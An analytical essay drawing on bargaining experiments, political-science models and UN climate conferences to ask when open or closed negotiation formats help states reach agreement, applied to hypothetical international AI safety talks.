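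Private talk thus strengthened two-member blocs at the expense of unity among all three members. Judged only by how long coalitions lasted, private talk could count as a success, even though one member got little or nothing in half of the outcomes.

About one message in twenty mentioned fairness, whether bargaining was public or private. Messages about forming a coalition differed more, making up 12% of private messages and 2% of public ones. Public talk therefore seems to have worked mainly by discouraging members from proposing to leave someone out when that person could read the message. Threats of punishment were rare and did not explain the equal divisions. In later games, the content of public messages no longer predicted the outcome. Baron and colleagues suggest that members had settled on equal shares in their first game and treated them as a norm from then on.

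Public talk also reduced the proposer's advantage over the other members, from roughly seven tokens without talk to about one. Private talk left the advantage almost unchanged.

In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* (2016), Agranov and Tergiman required all messages to be public in the setting where their players had bid against each other in private. The players competed less and the outcomes became more equal. Voters therefore undercut each other much more readily when the others cannot see them do it, and being able to talk is not enough to start a bidding contest.

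### When the proposer needs every vote

Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, repeated their five-player experiment with 155 students and changed only the voting rule, so that all five players had to vote yes. Players could again message anyone they liked, but this time they rarely wrote privately. Of the voters who discussed the game in its later rounds, about 90% wrote only to the whole group.

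| Result in the last five games under unanimity | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals that failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the original budget that players received | 85% | 99% |
| Average amount proposers asked for in first proposals | 68 tokens | 51 tokens |
| Final divisions that were exactly equal | 29% | 95% |

Chat raised the proposer's share under majority rule towards the 170 tokens that theory predicts, but lowered it to 50 under unanimity, where theory predicts 90.

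The likely reason is that a proposer who needs only two of four voters can replace anyone who insists on an equal share with someone who will accept less. Under unanimity, the proposer cannot replace anyone, so voters gain nothing by undercutting each other, and any of them can block a division they consider unfair. Under that rule, 80% of the later conversations about the game included appeals to fairness, while players asked for something for themselves in 21%. In the majority-rule experiment, fewer than 5% of players in a typical late game argued for fairness.

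Without chat, only 6% of first proposals failed in the first game, but nearly half were failing by the end, as proposers raised their average demand from 57 tokens to 68. In groups with chat, the average demand fell from 54 tokens to 51. As in the three-member committees, a norm seems to have formed early. In the last five games, 12 of the 75 groups with chat said nothing before the proposal, and more than 80% of those proposals were still equal splits.

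Delay in this game only destroys tokens. In real negotiations, waiting may bring better information or a larger benefit to share, so a low rate of delay is not always a good sign. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) studied groups whose budget might grow later. In theory, such groups may settle too soon under majority rule but never under unanimity, and the results supported this prediction.

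### Does open talk help the weakest party?

The players in these games started with equal power. States do not, and the experiments with unequal parties give a less tidy picture.

Swaab, Kern and colleagues (2009), in *Who Says What to Whom?*, ran two experiments on which negotiators get left out of a final deal. People who met face to face or shared a chat room excluded others less often than people who communicated privately by computer. The setting made the most difference to the weakest party. Physical presence can't be the whole explanation, since a shared chat room also reduced exclusion, but an earlier version of the paper reports that hearing and seeing each other reduced it further. Swaab and colleagues attribute the effect to more cooperative language and behaviour when everyone can follow the conversation.

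In *How communication links influence coalition bargaining*, Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003) restricted who could talk to whom in a three-person negotiation. Their results suggest that parties with poor alternatives to a deal benefit from restricted channels, especially if the others have to send their messages through them. Parties with good alternatives do better when communication is more public, because it encourages others to bid for their support. Putting small states in a common room may therefore hurt those with poor alternatives.

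Suppose A is the partner everyone wants, and B and C are both weak. If all three share a channel, B can see what C has offered A and must match or beat it, so A can demand more for its support. If A and C can communicate only through B, C can't outbid B without B knowing, and neither A nor C can make a deal that bypasses B. A government that carries messages between two powers that barely speak to each other may have some of B's advantage, but it would lose it if the two powers began to meet directly, in plenary or alone.

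The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate being included in a deal from getting good terms. When everyone talks together, a weak party may be more likely to be included, but it may also have to accept worse terms if the parties start bidding against each other for a place. The effect of open talks therefore depends heavily on what people say in the common channel.

In *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining*, McGinn, Milkman and Nöth (2009) first analysed 194 negotiations from an earlier experiment. Three participants bargained over mergers between their firms, and all of them could see every message and offer. Merging all three firms always created the most value. In 52% of the negotiations, the three reached a single three-way agreement. In another 39%, two made a deal first and the third joined later, and only 7% ended with one party permanently outside. The experiment had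 no private channel for comparison, so the low rate of exclusion may be due more to the value of the full merger than to publicity.

The content of the talk did make a difference. Participants divided the gains more equally when they talked about fairness, and less equally when they talked about bargaining power and competition. In a second experiment, McGinn and colleagues manipulated what people discussed before the game, and talk of fairness again led to more equal divisions than talk of competition. This makes it less likely that the first result arose only because people who already intended to share talked about fairness. For a chair, it suggests that what a plenary discusses first may matter as well as whether it is public, and that starting with what each country can offer could produce a very different bargain from starting with what they all need.

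### Public promises and private plans

Most real conferences have a plenary and private channels at the same time, and delegates can say different things in each. In *Talking Behind Your Back*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2018) created this situation in groups of three.

Each member had 10 units and chose how many to invest in a common pool, which the experimenters then multiplied by 1.8. Each member next divided a third of the pool between the other two and could keep none of it. Two members were partners who stayed together for all eight rounds, while the third, the lone member, joined a new pair each round. If all three invested everything and shared fairly, each would earn 18. The partners could instead give their whole thirds to each other. A lone member who expected this would invest nothing and keep 10. The partners would still average 18, so they could profit from collusion only if the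 lone member did not expect it.

When the partners chatted privately, the lone member saw a string of hash symbols as long as the hidden message. The lone member therefore knew that the other two were talking, and for how long, but not what about.

| Who could talk | Lone member's investment | Lone member's earnings | Each partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.8 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| The partners, in private | 3.6 | 9.1 | 19.1 |
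| The partners, in private and in a public channel that the lone member could only read | 5.9 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| Everyone, in private and in public | 7.8 | 13.0 | 18.9 |

Private talk between the partners hurt the lone member. Lone members who had invested everything received nothing back in 60% of cases, compared with 15% when nobody could talk. The group's combined earnings were about 47 units with or without this private talk, because the partners invested more as the lone member invested less. When everyone could talk, the total rose to about 51 out of a possible 54.

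Partners who had both a public and a private channel still talked privately in at least 60% of rounds, and some used the two channels to deceive the lone member. Among pairs who publicly promised fair shares and urged high investment, 19% were privately planning an unfair division when the lone member could only read the public messages, compared with 10% when the lone member could reply. Abbink and colleagues found that these deceptive pairs generally carried out their private plans. Pairs therefore broke fewer promises when the lone member could reply, and the lone member invested more.

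Lone members could respond by investing less, and they could also retaliate when dividing their own third of the pool. Even when both partners had invested the same amount, lone members often gave everything to one and nothing to the other, especially when they were excluded from the conversation. Abbink and colleagues interpret this as revenge on a randomly chosen partner or as an attempt to disturb the partners' relationship.

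A state outside a drafting group may be unable to change the text, but it can likewise do less to carry out an agreement that depends on its later help, for example in reporting AI incidents or tracking chip shipments. The experiment suggests that it might do so just because it has seen others meet without it, since lone members invested less from the first round when the partners could talk privately without them.

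### From laboratory votes to consensus and open signature

Consensus is the closest to unanimity of the decision rules that states use, although it requires only that nobody object. By analogy with the five-player game, private consultations should lower weaker states' demands less under consensus than under a rule that lets the drafters proceed without those states' agreement. Delegates should also have more reason to make their case openly under consensus.

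This inference has a gap because none of the experiments described here shows what happens when a group needs everyone's agreement but its members can talk only in private. A chair who builds a consensus text through a series of bilateral meetings puts delegations in that position. When Agranov and Tergiman required unanimity, they left both channels open, and their players chose the public one.

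Unanimity also protected players only as long as they all wanted a deal, which they did because everyone lost money when a vote failed. In the earlier example of a demand for inspections, the AI power wanted the demand to fail. Although a unanimity rule stops a drafter from discarding a state, it made the bloc the easiest kind to break, because an outsider can wreck an agreement that needs every member by winning over just one.

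A text that is open for signature looks more like majority rule, because the sponsor can go ahead without any particular country. If the sponsor offers signatories something scarce, such as advanced chips or seats on a body that sets standards, governments have reason to approach it privately and ask for less than their rivals. If any country may sign and there is nothing scarce to gain, governments have no such reason to compete, and a sponsor that wants many signatories has to attract them, perhaps by weakening the text. States that do not sign may still be affected by the agreement, but they keep their existing rights, unlike outvoted players in the game, who received nothing.

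Money also makes agreement easier because an equal division is obvious. Five players with 250 tokens can all see that each would get 50, and a single message is enough to propose it. AI safety has no such obvious solution. A duty to admit inspectors to the largest training facilities could be worded identically for every state and still fall almost entirely on the few that have such facilities. Each side could then defend its preferred text as the fair one, and doing so in public might harden the disagreement instead of settling it.

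The participants were mostly university students, bargaining anonymously for modest sums. Agranov and Tergiman's players earned about $20 for an hour under a unanimity rule. Groups had three or five members, so everyone could read every message in a minute or two, which is impossible among 193 delegations. In most of the studies, players also changed groups after each game, while diplomats deal with the same colleagues for years. Baranski and Kagel note that repeated dealings might make bargaining less aggressive and give players more reason to keep promises, and that their players had no ideology or policy at stake.

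The participants in these experiments also spoke only for themselves. They could agree to an equal split in front of the whole group without having to explain it to a minister, a legislature or a domestic industry that had expected more. The experiments therefore include the embarrassment of proposing a selfish deal in public, but not the consequences a delegate may face at home for making a generous one.

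## Why do states often agree in small closed rooms when they cannot in plenary?

The best-known reason for moving difficult talks behind closed doors is that a concession that looks sensible to other negotiators may look like surrender at home. A small room may also help because fewer people have to agree on each sentence, and because delegates can admit doubts and trade one issue for another. Some of these advantages come from having few states present and others from having no audience, so a chair may be able to get some of them by holding a private meeting that includes every state.

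### Fewer objections, franker answers and trades

If each state independently has a 1% chance of objecting to any given sentence in a draft, that sentence has a 92% chance of getting past eight states but only a 14% chance with 193. Eight drafters can therefore settle a text much faster. The other 185 states can still object when they see the text, so most of the time saved is lost unless the drafters know what the absent states will refuse.

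Privacy may also make it easier for delegates to admit what they do not know, such as whether a test result shows that an AI model is dangerous. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled a committee of two people who decide for an employer whether to change a policy. Both must vote for the change for it to pass. Able members know the right answer, while less able members have only a hint that is right more often than not. All members care only about appearing able.

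If the employer sees only the decision, members tell each other how sure they are and follow whoever is better informed. If the employer watches the whole discussion, nobody admits to being unsure. Unsure members also stick to their first opinion after they have come to think it wrong, because switching would reveal their doubt. If half of all members are able and the rest are right 60% of the time, the model implies that a secret committee makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. A watched committee fails to make a needed change 36% of the time, though it makes an unneeded one only 4% of the time.

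In Fehrler and Hughes's laboratory experiment, committees whose discussions and votes were both public made more mistakes than secret ones. Committees that published only their votes made about as many mistakes as the fully public ones, although the researchers had expected publishing votes to do no harm if the discussion stayed private. Delegates may therefore be less candid in a private meeting if they know their individual positions will become public afterwards.

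Delegates may also hesitate to reveal which issues matter most to them, since others can then demand more in return for agreeing. But they cannot find trades without revealing some of these priorities. Suppose a duty to report AI incidents would benefit state A by 8 units and harm state B by 3, while shared access to computing power would benefit B by 8 and harm A by 3. Each state would block the measure that harms it if the two were negotiated separately, but adopting both would leave each state 5 units better off. A public session makes this trade harder to arrange, because the industry that would bear A's loss hears about the concession before A has secured anything in return.

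Some trades take place over years. LSE's *Taming of the shrews* (2025) describes an informal norm under which the EU's heads of government extend goodwill to colleagues and expect the same when they need it. Domestic politics often tempts them to break the norm.

### The least enthusiastic state

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described what happens when states cannot make such trades. Under his *law of the least ambitious programme*, if all the important parties must agree and they judge a measure only on its merits, they will adopt nothing stronger than the least enthusiastic party will accept. For example, five states that would accept at most 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12 inspections a year will agree on 2.

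Moving the talks to a smaller room doesn't change this if the text still needs consensus among all five states. A small group can help by finding a trade or payment that persuades the reluctant state to accept more. Otherwise, the other four can agree on 5 only without that state.

*Regional versus Global Cooperation for Climate Control* (Asheim, Froyn, Hovi and Menz, 2006) argues that two regional treaties can sustain more cooperation than a single global one. The argument is about membership as well as format, because the states sign different treaties instead of meeting separately to negotiate the same one. In the paper's model, countries decide repeatedly whether to cut emissions, and no court can force them to. Members punish a cheat by suspending their own cuts for a while. The threat works only if they would rather carry it out than forgive the cheat and resume cooperation at once.

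Suppose a country's cut costs it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. In a treaty of four, each member gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 a year. If one cheats, the treaty requires it to make its cut the next year while the other three suspend theirs. Those three each get 1 that year, more than the 0.5 they would get by forgiving, so the threat is credible. In a treaty of five, punishing would still bring the others 1 each, but forgiving would bring 1.5. They would therefore forgive, and a country tempted to cheat can foresee this. One such treaty can sustain cooperation among at most four countries. Two can sustain it among eight, provided each treaty punishes only its own cheats and members care about next year almost as much as this year.

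*A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (Froyn and Hovi, 2008) later showed that one treaty can provide the same benefit if only some of its members punish violations. Eight countries could sign a treaty under which three of them suspend their cuts after a violation. Those three would get 5 by punishing and 4.5 by forgiving, as they would with two treaties. The benefit comes from limiting how many countries punish, so it is not a strong reason to divide the membership of an AI agreement.

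### Why a watched negotiator holds out

*Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers at home for retreating from a public position. Negotiators sometimes expose themselves to these costs deliberately. Suppose states A and B are negotiating how much notice inspectors must give. A would accept up to 30 days and B as few as 10, so both would accept any figure from 10 to 30. If A's minister promises on television never to accept more than 15, B may have to settle for 15 or less. But if B's minister has promised to insist on at least 20, no figure satisfies both. *Transparency vs efficiency* (Hagemann and Franchino, 2016), in reviewing earlier work, describes how public commitments can win one negotiator a better deal but make failure more likely when several negotiators use them.

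Negotiators may take a hard line in public even if they have promised nothing. The political scientist David Stasavage explained why in *Open-door or closed-door* (2004), using a model in which two representatives bargain. Neither public is sure that its representative shares its views, and the representatives know more than their publics about what the other side will accept. Each representative cares about the agreement and about whether their own public thinks they are loyal.

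In a simplified version with invented figures, a delegate is negotiating the number of inspections a year. The other side will accept 8 if it is flexible and 4 if it is not. The two cases are equally likely, and only the delegate knows which is true. Some 80% of delegates are loyal and want as many inspections as they can get. The other 20% are too close to the AI industry and would rather ask for 4 even if the other side would accept 8.

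If all delegates ask for what they really want, the public can trust anyone who asks for 8 inspections. A request for 4 is ambiguous because it could come from a loyal delegate facing an inflexible opponent (40% of all cases) or from a disloyal delegate (20%). The public therefore concludes that someone who asks for 4 has a two-in-three chance of being loyal. Suppose a loyal delegate knows that the other side will refuse 8, and values each inspection at 1 and the public's complete trust at 15. Asking for 4 brings an agreement worth 4 and trust worth 10, for a total of 14. Asking for 8 makes the talks fail but brings trust worth 15, so the delegate asks for 8.

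Other loyal delegates reason the same way, and disloyal ones also ask for 8 to hide their disloyalty. The public then learns nothing from a demand for 8, and its trust falls back to 80%. Still, nobody asks for less, because that would look disloyal. The public gets 8 inspections half the time and none the other half, an average of 4.

When talks are closed, the public sees only the result. If they fail, it cannot tell which side was unreasonable, so its trust stays at about 80%, which is worth 12 to the delegate. A loyal delegate facing an inflexible opponent now does better by taking the agreement, which is worth 14 in total, and the average rises to 5.6 inspections. But the public loses control over disloyal delegates, who can accept 4 inspections from an opponent that would have given 8 and claim they could do no better. Open talks are therefore more attractive when the public has good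 reason to distrust its delegates, or when a hard demand is likely to succeed.

*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar result by assuming that the public doubts its negotiator's skill rather than their loyalty. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when people at home can watch, because they want to look skilled. This may explain why public bargaining looked so much better in Agranov and Tergiman's laboratory, where the players had no public at home watching them.

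### What happened when the EU opened its doors

Stasavage supported the model with eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and a more recent dispute over the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. The Council has since become a useful test case because it is now much more open to the public. An early draft of Mareike Kleine's *Negotiating with your mouth full* describes Council deliberations as almost entirely secret until the late 1990s. A 2001 regulation made public access to documents the rule, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 let the public watch legislative debates on live video.

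Cross, in *Striking a pose*, found that Council negotiators tended to take more extreme opening positions when outsiders could observe them. This fits Stasavage's model, but the finding covers only opening positions, and governments that start further apart may still compromise.

Hagemann and Franchino argue that one kind of openness, a public record of each government's position, can even make agreement easier. In their model, a government threatens to block a law unless it gets an amendment, and the threat may be a bluff. Suppose a government gains 4 from a successful bluff but loses 1 by drafting the amendment. If bluffing in public would damage its reputation by more than 3, it won't bluff, so the others can take such threats seriously and give way. If the damage is only 1, and only one in five governments would really block the law, the others will reject half of the amendments that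 come with a threat. The talks then fail 10% of the time, because half of the serious governments have their amendments rejected.

Hagemann and Franchino's data on Council law-making from 1999 to 2014 show no fall in the number of laws after the new transparency rules. The number fell after the EU admitted new members in 2004 and 2007, and again after the Lisbon Treaty. But governments disagreed more openly. On average, about 16% of laws drew a vote against or an abstention in the first four years, and close to 35% in the last four. In 23 interviews with politicians and senior officials, nobody thought that public records had generally made agreement harder. Hagemann and Franchino do not present this as a strict test, because the Council nearly doubled in size over the same period and several of its rules changed.

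Several interviewees made an exception for important decisions that require unanimity, where a public record could make agreement harder. This matters for AI safety talks that work by consensus. More than 85% of the Council's laws needed only a qualified majority, and most were technical or attracted little public interest.

Ministers may also have kept agreeing because they moved the hardest conversations out of the formal sessions. In the published version of *Negotiating with your mouth full*, Kleine and Huntington (2024) examined three decades of Council meetings and found that ministers made much more use of informal breaks, especially lunches, and often discussed controversial topics in them. The use of breaks varied with transparency reforms and with governments' worries about Eurosceptic opposition at home.

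According to Kleine's draft, each member state sends one person to the lunch, usually the minister, while an ordinary session has several people per delegation. Nobody takes minutes, and staff cannot listen from another room. The lunch is private, but it excludes no government. Kleine and Huntington conclude in *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (2024) that it helps. If so, a chair may be able to get the benefit of privacy without choosing a small group. Their data show a change in where ministers talk, but not how the same disputes would have ended without the lunches.

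Evidence from the Council's working groups, where officials from the member states prepare decisions in private, suggests that privacy alone does not make people reason with each other. Naurin's *Safe Enough To Argue* (2007), later published as *Most Common When Least Important* (2009), used survey data from all the member states to distinguish arguing, in which officials discuss a proposal on its merits, from bargaining. Arguing was common, but how common varied considerably between groups. The most powerful and best-connected officials did most of it, and officials turned to bargaining when they had more to lose and less control over the result. The surveys, described in *The Negotiations in the Council of the European Union Dataset* (Naurin, Johansson and colleagues, 2022), covered 11 working groups and committees and ran every third year from 2003 to 2021. They rely on officials' accounts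 of their own negotiations, and officials may prefer to think of themselves as arguing.

Research on EU foreign policy deals more directly with groups that leave some states out. *Informal groups in EU foreign policy* (2024) finds that they have generally been small, like-minded and dominated by individual member states, but credits them with the cooperation the wider system needed to act coherently. Lovato (2024), in *How informality keeps multilateralism going*, gives the example of Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, when EU foreign ministers could not agree on a response in formal meetings and an informal solution followed.

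### What happens when like-minded states meet alone

A caucus is private and often small, but its members begin on the same side, which can make wider agreement harder. People who lean one way tend to lean further that way after talking only to each other, an effect psychologists call *group polarization*. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969), in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, found it among French students, who became more favourable to President de Gaulle and more critical of Americans after group discussions.

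For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative. In small groups with others from their own city, participants discussed three issues, including whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. Support for the treaty rose in the liberal groups and fell in the conservative ones, and opinions within the groups became more alike. If delegates respond in the same way, caucuses will unite each bloc but move the blocs further apart.

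Two common explanations for polarization are that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and that they want to be seen as good members. But blocs can also harden their positions without any change of opinion, as the Group of 77 did in the 1970s to protect the deal among its members. A tougher demand after a caucus is therefore not good evidence of polarization.

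Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on who is in the group and how it runs its discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which American voters from both parties discussed policy in mixed groups with moderators and balanced briefing papers. The two sides moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015), some Finnish participants discussed immigration in like-minded groups, again with moderators and rules. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in these groups. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) then compared like-minded groups with and without such rules, and found that only the groups without them became more extreme.

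These participants were citizens giving their own opinions, whereas delegates have instructions, so a caucus can harden its position only as far as its members' governments allow. A caucus is also unlikely to have a neutral moderator, since its chair is there to defend the bloc. Mixed groups are easier to arrange. A conference chair could ask delegates from several blocs to work through a technical question together before the blocs meet separately to settle their demands.

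### When closure helps and when it hides a split

Privacy can let governments make concessions without penalty, but it cannot create an agreement if their real limits don't overlap. In the example of notice for inspections, a private meeting could rescue a deal between 10 and 30 days that public promises had blocked. If B's true minimum were 40 days, the delegates could still agree on a text, but only by using a vague phrase such as "reasonable notice". A could then tell its legislature that this means two weeks, and B could tell its AI companies that it means two months. In plenary, another delegation might have asked them to specify the number of days.

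Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart, because governments are most secretive when they disagree. Cross found that the Council withheld its records much more often on matters that divided the member states. Few published papers may therefore indicate disagreement rather than unity.

Governments in a closed room can also agree on terms that harm states outside it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this happens in the World Trade Organization, whose members must try to settle disputes in private consultations before they litigate. Privacy makes a settlement more likely, but it also lets the two sides strike a deal that disadvantages other states. An AI power and one of its critics could similarly agree on inspections that protect the critic's trade secrets but not those of other states.

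The best time to end the secrecy probably depends on what the delegates are discussing. In Fehrler and Hughes's experiment, committee members were trying to establish a fact and wanted to look competent, and they shared less information when they knew their votes would become public. Officials in Hagemann and Franchino's study of the Council found recorded positions useful, since members mostly needed to know how firmly other governments held their positions. A chair of AI safety talks might therefore keep technical discussions unattributed permanently, but ask each state to record its position on the final text. A government that had kept quiet in the closed room would then have to commit itself or object.

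## When do absent states accept what a small group has drafted?

A small group can agree on every sentence of a text and still fail, because under consensus any state that was absent from the group can object when the text returns to the plenary. The UN climate talks allow a comparison because the same body drafted in different ways at Copenhagen in 2009, Cancún in 2010 and Paris in 2015, and had no voting rule at any of the three.

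| | Copenhagen | Cancún | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the small group | The Danish host | States could join as they wished | Blocs chose their own representatives |
| How other states learned of its work | Mainly from leaks and news reports | By attending, or from the organisers | From new drafts each morning and regular plenary updates |
| How the text returned to everyone | At 3 a.m., with an hour to read it | The president released it on the last day | The president announced it in the morning and released it after lunch |
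| Result | The conference "took note" of it | Adopted over Bolivia's objection | Adopted |

### Copenhagen: an hour to decide

Denmark, the host, lost many delegates' trust before its small group met. In the first week, the *Guardian* published a leaked draft, apparently of a compromise text that Denmark had been preparing in private. On 16 December, Denmark announced that it would present two texts of its own. Delegations argued about this for a whole day before agreeing to use only the texts their own working groups had written. Denmark had reason to want something shorter, because the main working text had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disagreements, according to the *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks.

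The next evening, the EU, Japan, Colombia, the Marshall Islands and many others asked for a "friends of the chair" group. The Group of 77 and China replied that such a group would have to be open-ended and let blocs select their own representatives. Venezuela objected that members of the same bloc disagreed on some issues. On 18 December, the Danish prime minister convened a group of leaders anyway. The group represented about 28 hand-picked countries according to *How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad, 2026), and 26 according to *Copenhagen ends by only “noting” an Accord after much wrangling* (Khor, 2009).

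The closed meeting at Copenhagen worked well for drafting. Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, compared Copenhagen with Cancún using 55 confidential interviews with negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, hosts and observers. Interviewees said that the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa argued more constructively in their exclusive meeting on the last day of Copenhagen than delegates had elsewhere at the conference, and that they reached a compromise on the core issues.

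The text, called the Copenhagen Accord, ran into trouble when it went to the other states. President Obama announced it to the press before they had received it, and many delegates first read about it on the internet. The plenary opened at 3 a.m., and the Danish prime minister gave delegations an hour to decide. Bolivia protested at having 60 minutes to settle the "lives of millions of people". More than seven hours later, the conference agreed to "take note" of the Accord, which in UN usage, Third World Network explains, means neither approving nor rejecting it. Countries that supported the Accord could register individually, which made a text meant for consensus more like one open for signature.

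The record of the debate suggests that only a few states opposed the Accord. Most blocs wanted to adopt it, including the African Group, the least developed countries and the alliance of small island states, and the United States counted "five or six parties" against it. Tørstad concludes that the root cause of the failure was procedural, but describes wider opposition, with a significant portion of states rejecting the Accord on the spot. At the start of the conference, Papua New Guinea had proposed allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Under that rule, the Accord would almost certainly have passed.

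However, many governments that were ready to adopt the text may still have disliked how it was produced. Tørstad cites a systematic analysis of government statements in which negative assessments of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one.

Copenhagen also showed that members of a bloc may reject a text even when their spokesperson helped draft it. Grenada, which had represented the small island states in the drafting, told the plenary that it stood by the document and the process, but Tuvalu, a member of the same alliance, refused to accept the document. Algeria supported it for the African Group, while Sudan, an African state speaking for the Group of 77, condemned it. Even China, one of the drafters, later questioned what it would mean to associate with a text negotiated by a "very small group".

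Wounded pride explains some of these objections, but a state that felt no insult could have had good reason to refuse. Suppose the text is worth 4 to a state if it contains nothing harmful, and −20 if it contains a damaging clause that the state has overlooked. The state should accept only if it thinks the chance of such a clause is below one in six. A delegation that has followed successive drafts might put the chance at one in twenty. A delegation with an hour to read a new text in the middle of the night might put it at one in four, and should object even if the text is harmless.

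### Cancún: open doors and one overruled objection

Mexico, the next host, promised there would be "no Mexican text". Its organisers visited or consulted countries that had felt neglected in Copenhagen, including Bolivia, Venezuela and their allies. At the conference, any state could join the informal meetings on the main unresolved issues. In the second week, ministers from developed and developing countries led consultations on those issues. The conference president, Foreign Minister Patricia Espinosa, did release a compromise text on the last day, but delegates gave her a standing ovation for it.

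All of Monheim's interviewees said the Copenhagen process lacked transparency, and 97% called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76% called the process transparent and 87% called it inclusive. The two conferences' reputations differ greatly, but the interviewees already knew which one had succeeded, and people tend to remember a failed process as worse than it seemed at the time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 2009 that the vast majority of countries considered the Copenhagen talks adequately representative.

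Neither Cancún nor Copenhagen reached consensus in the strict sense. Bolivia explicitly objected to the Cancún text, but Espinosa ruled that there was consensus, in what Monheim calls a borderline decision, and the other states accepted her ruling. In Copenhagen, where five or six states objected, the Danish prime minister told delegates that the consensus rule prevented adoption. Overruling one state is easier than overruling five or six, but the presidents' standing also differed. About 95% of interviewees expressed support for Espinosa. The Danish prime minister had taken over as president only for the final days, and he admitted to the plenary that he did not know "your rules".

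An inclusive process may therefore reduce the number of states that object and make the others willing to support a chair who overrules the remaining objectors. The second effect is less welcome to small states. Bolivia could attend every informal meeting in Cancún, but the text was adopted over its objection.

### Paris: open drafting, then secret bargaining

France had years to study Copenhagen. It invited heads of government to the opening of the Paris conference so that they could instruct their ministers to reach a deal, rather than write one themselves at the end. Throughout the two weeks, French officials held short meetings with every delegation and bloc. One Dutch negotiator recalled that the officials mostly listened, which helped them learn what each government could not accept.

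France paired a co-chair from a developed country with one from a developing country for the informal meetings, and let blocs choose their own representatives. Each morning, it circulated a new draft reflecting the previous day's discussions. It also gave some drafting work to delegations that had obstructed earlier talks. Tørstad reports that governments could recognise their own wording in the final agreement.

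The process was less open at the end than this account suggests. Walker and Bluth's *Paving the Way for Consensus* reports that France conducted the final days entirely in secret "Presidential consultations" and presented a chair's text, a single draft with its own proposals for bridging the remaining differences. Denmark had provoked a revolt by trying something similar. Walker and Bluth attribute the different reaction to the trust France had built and to regular plenary sessions at which it explained how the text was developing and what would happen next. Delegates who had seen where the draft came from were apparently willing to let France finish it in private.

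Much of this research comes from people with a professional interest in the answer. Monheim founded the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations, where Walker also worked. The centre advises governments that host conferences, and its clients have included the French presidency of the climate talks. The account of what France did is probably reliable, since other researchers describe the same practices, but the centre has an obvious reason to believe that good management matters.

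### The Vienna setting: spokespersons at an open table

Another way to avoid surprising the absent states is to let them watch. Negotiators tried this after talks on a biosafety treaty to govern trade in living genetically modified organisms collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The chair, Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr, reconvened delegates in Vienna that September. Each of five blocs sent a few spokespersons to one table, and the other delegates watched from the same room. Negotiators used this *Vienna setting* again in Montreal, where states adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000.

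The Vienna setting was as fast as a small group because only a few people spoke. But the blocs chose the speakers, and other members could hear every concession as it happened. A delegate who disliked something could raise it with the spokesperson during the next break, weeks or hours before the final text. The Copenhagen group also included representatives of regional blocs, but the other members of those blocs could not hear what their representatives were agreeing to.

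A bloc with only a few voices at the table had to settle its position before it could speak. Bargaining over that position could have created unity, but the way the blocs formed suggests that much of it already existed. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay belonged to the Group of 77, but they were also large crop exporters and negotiated alongside the United States, Canada and Australia in what delegates called the Miami Group. Most other developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group. The developing countries with the strongest reasons to break ranks were therefore negotiating separately before the Vienna meeting began.

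The format may still have helped to hold these new blocs together. A member that wanted to contradict its spokesperson had to do so in front of its allies, whereas a delegate in a private meeting can make a separate offer without their knowledge. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know what each member wanted before its bloc caucused and what it would have accepted alone. They can't learn either from the spokespersons' public positions. The most cautious interpretation is that shared interests created the blocs and the open format made members less willing to leave them.

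A disadvantage of an open table is that spokespersons may hesitate to make concessions in front of their own side, as ministers do when voters are watching. In the biosafety talks, though, the people watching were negotiators who had heard the other blocs' arguments for themselves and could judge whether a concession was necessary. The format might work less well if the meeting were webcast.

### Did procedure make the difference?

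Governments could have accepted the later climate texts for reasons unrelated to who drafted them. Monheim finds it unlikely that their interests changed between Copenhagen and Cancún, which took place only a year apart, when the costs of climate change and of cutting emissions were much the same. This argument is weaker for Paris, which came six years after Copenhagen. Writing for LSE, Monheim also notes that agreement came with lower ambition. If states were accepting a less demanding text, Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would explain some of the success.

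Agreement among the major powers alone cannot explain the difference, because the United States, China and the other major powers backed the final compromise at all three conferences. Such agreement could still be necessary, since no text in the three cases succeeded against a major power's opposition. Tørstad advises hosts to secure agreement among the most powerful delegations before the conference begins, and the United States and China had announced their climate targets together a year before Paris. Good procedure in Paris may have mattered mostly because the two countries had already struck that bargain.

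The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that negotiators in Cancún had learned from the failure in Copenhagen. They could build on the substance of the Copenhagen Accord, and they knew what others would refuse. They also feared a second failure would end the UN process. Small countries had particular reason to worry, because powerful countries might then negotiate among themselves in meetings that small countries could not influence.

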